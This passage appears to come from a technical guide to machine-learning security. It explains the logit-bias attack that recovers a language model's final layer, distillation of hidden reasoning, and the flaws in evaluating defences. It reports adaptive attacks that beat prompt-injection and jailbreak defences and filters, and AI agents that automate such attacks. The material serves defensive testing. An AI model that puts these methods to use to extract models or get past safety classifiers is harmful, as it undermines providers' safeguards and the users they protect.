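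The defences that did reduce label-only leakage change how the model is trained. Strong regularisation, which penalises large weights, and differentially private training, which limits any one record's influence, both made the models less accurate. Combining differentially private training with features learned from other, non-private data gave the best balance between privacy and accuracy. Operators of a service with sensitive training data should therefore deal with membership inference before deployment, because limiting the model's outputs can only slow the attack.

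### Recovering a language model's final layer

Language-model interfaces can return log-probabilities, which are the logarithms of the probabilities of the most likely next tokens. They can also offer logit bias, which lets a customer add a number to a chosen token's logit before the softmax. A developer might subtract 100 to stop the model from using a word.

Two studies from March 2024 showed that these features together reveal part of the model. Both rely on the shape of the final layer, which multiplies the model's last internal vector by a matrix $W$ to produce one logit per token:

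$$z = W\,g(\text{prompt})$$

The vector $g$ has a few thousand entries (the model's width), while $z$ may have 100,000. All possible outputs therefore lie in a space of only a few thousand dimensions. If the width were only 2, any third output would be a weighted sum of the first two, provided those two were independent. An attacker can collect outputs for different prompts until each new one is a weighted sum of earlier ones, and the number of independent outputs is then the width. With enough outputs, the attacker can also recover $W$, except for an unknown mixing of its columns.

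The attacker first needs the full set of logits, although the interface returns only the top five log-probabilities. Suppose a token's logit is 12 below that of the top token. The attacker adds a bias of 10, which brings the token to within 2 of the top and into the returned list. The two log-probabilities then differ by 2, and adding back the bias gives the original difference. In general, if $y_i$ and $y_R$ are the log-probabilities of the biased token and the top token, and $B$ is the bias,

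$$z_i - z_R = y_i - y_R - B$$

Each query can reveal four tokens this way, because the top token takes the fifth place. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) also measured how many queries the attack needs with more restricted interfaces.

| What the interface allows | Queries per logit | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Top five log-probabilities and a free choice of bias | 0.25 | 23 bits |
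| Only the top log-probability, and a bias of either 0 or −1 | 1.0 | 6 bits |
| No log-probabilities, but a free choice of bias | 3.7 | 18 bits |

Without log-probabilities, the attacker raises a token's bias until the model outputs that token. The smallest bias that works equals the difference between that token's logit and the logit of the token the model would otherwise output. This is the same kind of search used to find the logistic regression's boundary, but it also recovers the scale, because the bias is in the same units as the logits. Removing log-probabilities while still letting users set the bias makes the attack about 15 times as expensive but doesn't stop it.

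With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues tested the attack on five of its models. They found widths of 1,024 for ada and 2,048 for babbage, and recovered the final layers for $4 and $12. Finding the widths of two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo cost $200 and $800. OpenAI confirmed these two widths but asked the researchers not to publish them. The researchers estimated that recovering the final layers of these two models would cost $2,000 and $8,000, and did not try.

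In *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) independently attacked GPT-3.5 Turbo for less than $1,000. Their measurements indicated a width between 4,600 and 4,650, but they estimated 4,096 because developers usually choose powers of two and a few hundred corrupted outputs would have inflated the measurement. That explanation is plausible, but it means the published figure is partly a guess.

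Neither study recovered a whole model. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack beyond the final layer and no immediate practical consequence of knowing that layer. The attack matters mainly because it obtained exact parameters of a commercial model through ordinary features of its interface.

### What providers changed and what still leaks

After Carlini and colleagues notified them, OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. In 2023, OpenAI had already stopped customers from requesting log-probabilities for the tokens in their own prompts.

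Carlini and colleagues suggest several further defences:

- The provider can forbid biases and log-probabilities in the same request while allowing each separately.
- It can replace the free choice of bias with a list of blocked tokens, which serves some of the same customers and prevents the attack.
- It can add noise to the logits, though enough noise to stop the attack may make them less useful.
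- It can add artificial dimensions to the final layer, so that the model appears wider than it is. The researchers made a 768-wide GPT-2 look 1,024 wide.

Finlayson and colleagues point out a weakness in relying on cost to deter attackers. Once an attacker has collected enough full outputs to describe the space they lie in, anyone with that description can reconstruct a new output from about 4,000 logits instead of 100,000, if the model's width is 4,096. If the first attacker published the description, others would pay about a 24th of the usual cost for each output. Retraining the final layer would make the description out of date.

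Many interfaces to leading models still return the top 20 log-probabilities, according to *What do your logits know?* (Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues, 2026). A user who gets no log-probabilities can estimate the larger ones by asking the same question repeatedly, provided the model chooses its tokens at random. Measuring a probability of 0.84 to within one percentage point takes about 5,200 answers, so the method is practical for a few tokens but not for a whole vocabulary.

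The values can also reveal things about the input that nobody asked about. Fedzechkina and colleagues, at Apple, showed pictures to three open models and asked whether each picture contained a certain object, to be answered in one word. They trained linear classifiers to predict other facts about the picture from the logits for that answer. The two largest logits, for "Yes" and "No", contained little information except about things that affected the answer, such as blur. With more logits, the classifiers could reliably predict the object's size and material when the question had mentioned only its colour and shape. They could also predict some properties of other objects in the picture.

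Confidence scores can expose private material when a company combines it with a customer's question and passes the scores back. There is no such risk when the customer supplied the whole input, such as a picture. Finlayson and colleagues cite earlier work that reconstructed hidden prompts from a language model's probabilities, a form of inversion that recovers the input instead of the training data. A company that adds confidential instructions or documents to its prompts should therefore remove log-probabilities from the responses it sends its own customers, even if its supplier provides them.

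### Copying by distillation and the hiding of reasoning

Most people who want to copy a language model don't need its exact parameters. In distillation, they collect a large number of its answers and train another model, the student, to produce similar ones. Token probabilities make each answer more informative, because they also show the student which other tokens were possible and how likely each one was. But the student can be trained on the text alone, so removing the probabilities doesn't prevent distillation.

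Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, which gives a student model trained on their outputs many steps to imitate as well as the final answer. In January 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that it had fine-tuned smaller open models on about 800,000 examples produced with its reasoning model R1. One of these students, with 32 billion parameters, solved 72.6% of the problems in a 2024 mathematics competition. The same base model reached 47.0% when DeepSeek trained it by reinforcement learning instead. These results show how useful reasoning text can be to someone copying a model, but not how easily an outsider could get it, because DeepSeek was distilling its own model and could select the examples.

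Some developers hide this text. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it showed users a summary of the reasoning and gave competitive advantage as one reason for withholding the original. Anthropic goes further and, as described earlier, blocks attempts to extract Claude Opus 5's reasoning. These measures show that the companies consider the text valuable, but not how much hiding it slows copying.

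Hiding a model's reasoning will probably delay copying rather than prevent it. Someone copying the model can ask for a detailed explanation in the visible answer, which may be good training material even if it differs from the hidden reasoning. They can also have the student model attempt each problem many times and keep only the attempts that reach the original model's answer. This works best for problems with short, checkable answers, and less well for essays or long programming tasks. Summaries of the hidden reasoning also give the student some of the steps. A fair test would train two students with the same budget, one on the full reasoning and one on whatever a determined customer can obtain without it, and then compare their abilities.

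OWASP says that copying a model takes more queries when the model handles more diverse inputs. Copying all of a chatbot's abilities therefore takes far more queries than copying its skill at one kind of task, but a competitor may want only that one skill.

Hiding the reasoning also prevents honest users from checking where an argument went wrong. This loss is smaller than it appears, because the written reasoning is itself an output and may not describe the computation that produced the answer. Still, users who can read it may notice a false assumption or a misread document. The provider can keep the text for its own monitoring, and OWASP recommends comparing an AI agent's stated plans with the actions it then takes. But customers and outside researchers must then rely on the provider's account of the text.

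### What honest users lose

A model is calibrated if it is right about 80% of the time when it reports a probability of 0.8, and likewise for other probabilities. Calibrated scores let a customer choose when to rely on the model. Suppose an insurer uses the photograph service, a wrong label costs it $10, and having a person check a picture costs $1. The insurer should have a person check any picture whose label has a probability below 0.9, because the expected cost of an error is then more than $1. If the service returns only labels, the insurer has to check every picture or none.

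The service could meet this customer's needs by returning "accept" or "check" with each label instead of a probability. An attacker can still search for the point at which "check" becomes "accept". For a logistic regression, this second boundary is enough to recover the scale, which can't be recovered from labels alone, because the attacker knows, or can guess, that the boundary corresponds to a probability of 0.9. The attack takes more queries than it would with exact probabilities, and the customer loses nothing for this decision. However, customers with different costs would need different thresholds, and a customer who can choose the threshold can eventually measure the exact probability.

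Deliberately altered scores are the worst choice for such customers. MemGuard keeps the label but can change a probability of 0.6 to 0.95, and the insurer would then accept a picture that a person should have checked. A service that can't provide reliable probabilities should leave them out. OWASP makes an exception for medical and other safety-critical uses, where users need the confidence scores, but still recommends rounding them or adding a little noise. Noise, like any other change to the scores, should be tested to see whether it changes decisions that matter.

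In all these cases, the operator can keep the exact scores internally, use them to detect unusual inputs, and refuse to label pictures when the model's confidence is low. OWASP also suggests treating exceptionally high confidence as a weak sign of membership inference and reviewing it later. High confidence is common in normal use, so it is a poor reason to block an answer.

Outside auditors have no such access, but Finlayson and colleagues show how full log-probabilities can reveal changes that a provider hasn't announced. If the outputs change but still lie in the same space, the provider has probably changed a hidden prompt or retrained only part of the model. If the space changes too, it has probably retrained the whole model. The same method can show that a company is selling access to someone else's open model. In the researchers' tests on saved versions of open models, a single output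 was enough to identify the version that produced it.

Finlayson and colleagues conclude that these benefits outweigh the harm and that providers don't need to change their interfaces. Carlini and colleagues give more weight to security, because future attacks might extract more than one layer. For the final layer alone, Finlayson and colleagues have the better argument, since its width is of little use to a competitor. But the same log-probabilities also help people distil a model or recover a hidden prompt, and those risks differ between services. A provider worried about these risks could give full outputs to vetted auditors under contract and a shorter list to everyone else. The auditors would then need a way to confirm that they were testing the same model that the public uses.

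## Testing a defence and watching it in use

Many of the defences described so far did well in their inventors' tests but badly in other people's, usually because the inventors' attacks were too weak. An operator can easily make the same mistake, and the best protection is to decide what would count as failure before seeing any results.

### The order of a test

The tester first writes a claim that an experiment could prove false. For the photograph service, it might be: "An attacker who knows the detector, sends up to 10,000 queries and changes no pixel value by more than 8 out of 255 gets 'car' accepted for fewer than 5% of truck pictures. The detector flags at most 0.05% of legitimate pictures." As *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* points out, an attack that makes larger changes than the claim allows does not refute it, though it may show that the defence has little practical use.

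The tester also sets the attacker's access and budget in advance. The attacker should know everything about the defence except any secret random values, which must be easy to replace after a leak and impossible to work out from queries. A fixed random vector added to every output fails the second condition, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the actual one.

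Two papers from October 2026 on defences for AI agents show how to set an attacker's budget and compare defences fairly. In *RATION* (2026), the attacker gets a description of the defence, the user's request and the list of tools, and may run the agent up to 200 times per task. But the researchers optimised these attacks only against their own defence, and acknowledge that the rival defences may be weaker than the reported figures suggest. *APEX* (2026) describes a fairer comparison, in which the researchers optimised a separate attack against each defence.

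Next, the tester switches the defence off and runs the attack. If the attack fails against the undefended model, its failure against the defended model doesn't show that the defence works. With a randomised defence, the tester can first fix the random choice, get the attack to work, and then bring the randomness back gradually. Anyone who invents a new attack should also try it on a defence that others have already broken.

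The tester attacks the complete service only after that, and includes the detector in the attack's objective, as Carlini and Wagner did with their extra "adversarial" class. It is easy to choose a bad objective. Suppose an attack succeeds if the margin, which is the logit for "car" minus the logit for "truck", is positive and the detector's score is below 0.5. A tester might set the program to maximise the margin minus the score. A picture with a margin of 10 and a score of 0.9 would then be rated 9.1, while one with a margin of 1 and a score of 0.3 would be rated 0.7. The program would choose the first picture, which the detector catches, over the second, which gets through. Even a perfect search would fail, and the tester might credit the detector. Maximising the smaller of the margin and (0.5 − score) avoids this, because the smaller value is positive only when both conditions hold.

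### The worst result for each input

Suppose a tester tries three attacks on ten pictures. The first fools the service on pictures 1 to 4, the second on 4 to 7 and the third on 7 to 9. The average success rate is 37%, and the best single attack reaches 40%. But an attacker who has all three can fool the service on nine of the ten pictures.

The tester should therefore take the worst result for each picture before averaging. If $f(a(x))$ is 1 when the defence withstands attack $a$ on picture $x$ and 0 when it fails, the figure to report is

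$$\operatorname*{mean}_{x \in X}\; \min_{a \in A} f(a(x)) \quad \text{and not} \quad \min_{a \in A}\; \operatorname*{mean}_{x \in X} f(a(x))$$

The first expression gives 10% here and the second gives 60%. An average over attacks is even more misleading, because weak attacks lower it. Adding ten attacks that never work would cut the average success rate from 37% to about 8% without making the model any safer.

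Tests should include good general attacks as well as those adapted to the defence. In *RATION*, a fixed attack written with knowledge of the defence succeeded less often than the benchmark's ready-made attacks, perhaps because the benchmark's creators had already optimised theirs against another agent.

With language models, the worst test result can be due to luck. Suppose a tester tries 100 useless prompts on each question, and each prompt has a 1% chance of seeming to succeed because the model's answer varies or the grader makes a mistake. About 63% of the questions will then show at least one "success". The tester should rerun each prompt that seemed to succeed and report how often it works.

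### Attacks that fail for the wrong reason

Most strong attacks on image classifiers use the gradient to find adversarial examples, and a defence can make the gradient useless without removing those examples. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner named this effect in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* and described three forms of it.

Shattered gradients are missing or wrong. If a service rounds every pixel value to one of eight levels, a tiny change usually has no effect on the output, so the gradient is zero and doesn't show the attacker's program how to change the input. Stochastic gradients come from random choices in the defence, which make any single measurement of the gradient unreliable. Vanishing or exploding gradients occur when a defence runs its input through many rounds of computation, which can make the gradient extremely small or extremely large.

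The researchers found a way around each form. For shattered gradients, the attacker runs the real rounding step $g$ to compute the output, but pretends that it changes nothing when working out the direction:

$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\Big|_{x=\hat{x}} \approx \nabla_x f(x)\Big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}$$

The direction is slightly wrong at each step but good enough over many steps. The attacker deals with randomness by averaging the gradient over many random draws, and with the third form by rewriting the problem in variables that avoid the long computation.

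Five signs suggest that a defence has only broken the attacker's tool:

- An attack that takes one large step succeeds more often than one that takes many small steps.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box attack, although the white-box attacker has all the same information and more.
- An attack with no limit on the changes fails on some pictures, although it could simply replace the truck with a car.
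- Random changes within the limit produce adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed.
- Raising the limit does not raise the success rate.

The signs may not reveal every case. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* adds a few simple checks. If doubling the number of steps still improves the attack, the tester stopped too early. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the attacker may change each by up to 0.5, the attacker can turn any picture plain grey, so if a defence still labels pictures better than chance, the attack was faulty.

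Of nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, seven relied on obfuscated gradients. The new attacks completely broke six of these, including the detector based on local intrinsic dimensionality, and cut their accuracy to between 0% and 9%. The attacks partly broke the seventh. The other two defences both used adversarial training, and the better one kept 47% accuracy.

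### Thirteen defences that had claimed adaptive tests

The share of researchers who tested their defences with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. But in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) chose thirteen defences from leading conferences, each illustrating a different idea, and got past all of them. Most gave no more protection than an ordinary model. The teams behind twelve of the defences confirmed that the attacks worked, and the thirteenth team did not reply.

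Almost all the original papers included adaptive tests, but many reused an attack that had defeated an earlier defence without changing it to suit the new one. Others used objectives, like the margin-minus-score formula above, that can be maximised without a successful attack.

The successful attacks were simpler than the ones in the original papers and needed no new techniques. When a defence had many parts, Tramèr and colleagues identified the one or two most important to it and attacked those. Against several detectors, they picked an ordinary picture of another class and altered the original picture until its features inside the network matched those of the ordinary one. A detector that relies on those features then has little basis for flagging the altered picture, because they resemble a normal picture's features.

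Many researchers claimed that their defence worked better when combined with adversarial training, but several of these combinations were less robust than adversarial training alone. If the attack used in training rarely finds adversarial examples, the model never learns to resist stronger attacks.

### Twelve defences for language models

In tests published in October 2025, Nasr and colleagues showed that research on defences for language models had the same weakness. Most researchers had tested their defences against a fixed list of known prompts or a general-purpose attack that used little computation.

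The researchers used four kinds of attacker, all of which propose a prompt, score the result, keep the best attempts and try again. The gradient attacker uses the model's internals to choose tokens. The reinforcement-learning attacker is a language model that gets five tries per session and updates its parameters after a batch of sessions. The search attacker uses one language model to rewrite the most promising earlier attempts and another to score the results from 1 to 10, with up to 800 queries per case. The fourth attacker was a group of over 500 people in a public contest with $20,000 in prizes. The researchers tested each defence with the methods they thought most likely to work, so no defence faced all four.

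| Defence | What it does | Success of the adapted attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks trusted text for the model | Over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after outside material | Over 95% |
| RPO | Adds a protective prompt found by optimisation | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model against jailbreaks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model against prompt injection | 100% |
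| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model against prompt injection | 96% |
| Four filters | Classify text as safe or unsafe | 71% to 94% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether an input disrupts a secret test task | Over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task |
| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's task and compares its actions | 95% |

Fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% against MetaSecAlign. The search attack succeeded 76% of the time against MELON when the researchers gave it no information about the defence, and 95% when they supplied MELON's paper and code.

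Some of the figures depend on the model behind the defence. With GPT-5 Mini, the search succeeded 47% of the time against Spotlighting and 75% of the time with no defence. The headline result is therefore a little too sweeping, though a 47% success rate would still be unacceptable for an agent that can send email.

In each of the 29 scenarios that both the contest participants and the search attempted, at least one participant succeeded, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. This comparison favours the participants because it pools many people's attempts. Of the three people who tried all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search.

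The share of contest entries that succeeded is a poor measure of a defence. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent, 24% of entries succeeded against the PromptGuard filter, compared with 9% when there was no defence. A filter is very unlikely to make an attack easier, so the difference probably reflects who entered and how often they resubmitted a text that had already worked.

Automatic scores can also mislead. Against StruQ, the reinforcement-learning attacker earned a high score by repeating a phrase many times, without defeating the defence, so the researchers checked the successful attacks by hand.

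### The filters in that study

The four filters are small classifiers that look for prompt injections. Google's Model Armor is proprietary, and the other three are fine-tuned versions of the language model BERT. The table gives the results on AgentDojo, the set of simulated office and travel tasks. The last column counts only cases where the search succeeded.

| Filter | Tasks completed without an attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Fixed attack, Gemini | Search attack, Gemini | Search attack, GPT-5 Mini | Median queries to first success, Gemini |
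|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 75% | 13 |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 81% | 30 |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 49% | 46 |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 75% | 21 |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 56% | 22 |

PIGuard resisted attacks best, but it nearly halved the number of tasks the agent completed. PromptGuard barely reduced the agent's usefulness but stopped very little. Protect AI's 81% is not directly comparable with the 75% for no defence, because the researchers left out some tasks that this filter makes impossible.

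The attacker saw the filter's confidence score and decision after every try. Withholding the score might slow the search. Combining several filters did not stop the attacks. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers, as one part of a larger defence.

### What a large budget leaves out

Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with a great deal of computing power, because they wanted to find out whether each defence works, not how hard it is to break. We therefore can't use their success rates to test a more modest claim, such as that a filter makes an attack need ten times as much computing power.

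The query counts give some evidence of how much effort the attack took. The median rose from 13 queries with no filter to 46 with PIGuard, and rose less with the other filters. The attack hardly needed a large query budget against any one filter.

The study did not test what happens when an operator reacts to failed attempts. If each of the first 45 tries carried a 5% risk of losing the account, only about one attacker in ten would reach the 46th. Banning accounts helps less against prompt injection, because the attacker can practise on their own account and send the victim only the finished text. If a defence is meant to increase the time and resources an attack takes, tests should keep its bans and rate limits switched on, and count accounts and working hours as well as queries.

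### Attacks by AI agents

AI agents have cast doubt on the 2020 conclusion by Tramèr and colleagues that nobody could automate adaptive attacks because each defence needs its own. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) gave agents the code of 75 defences for image classifiers and 1,000 pictures to alter. Of the defences, 51 came from real research code and 24 from a course that presents known defences in a clean, simple form. An attack counted as successful if it cut the classifier's accuracy to less than half its normal level.

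In the first version, from March 2025, the best agent on real code used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and broke 11 of the 51 defences, or about 21%. It often failed long before the final attack. It got 31 defences to run in a usable form, obtained gradients for 22 and completed the final attack on 11. Where a defence had obfuscated gradients, the agent never found the right fix. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an outdated version of the software library TensorFlow. Each attempt on a defence cost about $0.50 to $4.

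The figures rose within months. In the conference version of *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the real defences. The strongest combination of agents broke 37% of the real defences and 87% of the course exercises. Those models are more than a year old, so current agents can probably do better.

Later studies had agents design general attacks. In *Claudini* (2026), an agent received the code of more than 30 published attacks and improved on them through about 100 experiments per run, with full access to the target model. One target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open OpenAI model that developers can use as a guard classifier. On 40 harmful questions the agent had not seen, the best published attack got past the guard 48% of the time, and the agent's attacks from two separate runs did so 75% and 80% of the time. The agent mostly recombined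 known ideas, and it did far worse when it started with only one published attack. These tests targeted only the guard, whereas a real attacker also has to get the protected model to comply.

*Agent Hacks Agents* (2026) describes an AI system that searches for reusable weaknesses in two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex. With one attack per unseen case, it succeeded 47% of the time on average, 14 percentage points more than the best alternative method, and it used fewer queries to develop its attacks. Part of the advantage may come from running on stronger language models.

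*Claudini* argues that every new defence should have to withstand this kind of automated attack. That is a reasonable minimum, since a run costs little compared with an expert's time. But surviving the attack is only weak evidence that a defence is robust, because even the best combination in *AutoAdvExBench* failed to break 63% of the real defences, and experts have broken many defences of the same kinds.

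### Expert hours

Government testers have started to measure safeguards by how long an expert needs to defeat them. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute compared two models released six months apart. The time its experts needed to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse rose from about ten minutes to over seven hours. The institute still found such a jailbreak for every system it tested.

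The time experts need to break a safeguard is a sensible measure when the safeguard is meant to make attacks take more effort, and a success rate on fixed prompts can't replace it. But the result depends on which experts took part, what tools they had and whether they had attacked a similar system before. It also covers only the first discovery of a jailbreak, which other people can reuse in seconds once it is published. Automated attacks replace hours of work with large numbers of queries, so testers should report both the hours and the number of queries.

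### When clean traffic changes

A threshold that was right at launch can become wrong without any attack. Customers of the photograph service might buy new phones whose cameras sharpen every picture, and the detector may then flag far more pictures. In Xiao's test on email replies, a change as small as new wording in the requests pushed false alarms well above their target.

The operator of a large service can see this in the daily number of alarms. If there are normally 5,000 false alarms a day, chance alone moves that number by only about 70, so a lasting rise to 5,500 means that something has changed. A smaller service with 10,000 requests a day and a false positive rate of 0.05% expects five false alarms a day, and by chance there will be ten or more about one day in 30. Its operator can instead count the requests that exceed a lower threshold, set so that 5% of clean traffic normally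 exceeds it. If that number rises from 500 to 600 a day, chance is an unlikely explanation.

More alarms can also mean more attacks, so somebody has to read a sample before changing the threshold. Recalibrating automatically on recent traffic is dangerous because that traffic may include attacks. Suppose the operator assumes the latest 2,000 requests are all legitimate and sets a new threshold that flags 1% of them. If the 40 highest-scoring requests are attacks, the new threshold flags only 20 of them and lets the other 20 through. A patient attacker could cause this deliberately. The operator should recalibrate on requests that reviewers have confirmed as legitimate, and then rerun the attack tests.

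Missed attacks raise no alarm, so the operator has to look for them among unflagged requests. A random sample is almost useless when attacks are rare. If five attacks slip through among 10 million daily requests, reviewers who read 1,000 random requests a day will find about one every five and a half years. They will find more by reading requests that score just below the threshold, requests on which two detectors disagree, and requests from accounts with earlier alarms.

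The operator can still estimate totals from such a sample by recording each request's chance of being selected. If reviewers read 5% of the requests just below the threshold and find six attacks in a month, that band probably contained about 120. This estimate doesn't cover attacks with very low scores, which only new attack tests are likely to reveal. The operator can also send known attacks through the live service every day to find out quickly if an update has disconnected the filter.

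A defence should be tested again after any change to the model, the filter or the code between them, even a change meant as an improvement. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) compared three Anthropic models on 7,826 harmful requests. One-shot persuasion succeeded 0.7% of the time against Claude Fable 5 and 9.5% of the time against its successor, Fable 5.1. An automated search succeeded at similar rates against both, 9.7% and 12.1%. A team that repeated only the search after the update would have missed the larger rise in successful persuasion. Old attacks are a good first check after an update, but a major change also needs attacks designed for the new system.

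### A filter that failed in production

In July 2019, researchers at the security company Skylight Cyber described a way to bypass CylancePROTECT, an antivirus product that used a machine-learning model to decide whether a program was safe to run. They ran the product on their own computers, as any customer could, and saw the score it gave each file.

The researchers discovered that a second mechanism could override the model for certain families of programs, apparently to correct its mistakes. The model seemed to have had trouble with a popular computer game, and the correction strongly favoured files that resembled the game. When the researchers added harmless text from the game to malicious programs, the product accepted all ten of the most common malicious programs of May 2019 and nearly 90% of a larger sample of 384.

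Cylance, by then part of BlackBerry, confirmed the weakness within days but disputed that the bypass was universal. It corrected the scoring on its servers first, then sent an update to customers' computers. The company said it had added tamper checks to the code that reads files, changed the model to detect when a few features had too much influence, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate.

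A test on unaltered malicious files would not have exposed this flaw, because the model recognised those files well. The weakness was in an exception, and operators often add exceptions after complaints about false alarms. The photograph service, for example, might exempt customers with security cameras from its query-series detector. Each exception changes the defence, so the operator has to attack the system again with the exception in place.

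### What EU law requires

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act makes some of this a legal duty for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. These systems must have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifetime. Where appropriate, their providers must take measures to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" threats including poisoned training data, inputs designed to make the model make a mistake, and attacks on confidentiality.

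It does not set a maximum success rate for attacks or specify a test. A provider has to judge what is appropriate to the risk. A written threat model with the results of adaptive tests would support that judgement far better than a score on a fixed list of attacks.

These duties apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them from the original dates of August 2026 and August 2027. A service that labels cars and dogs would probably not count as high-risk. Since August 2025, Article 55 has separately required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to carry out and document adversarial testing.
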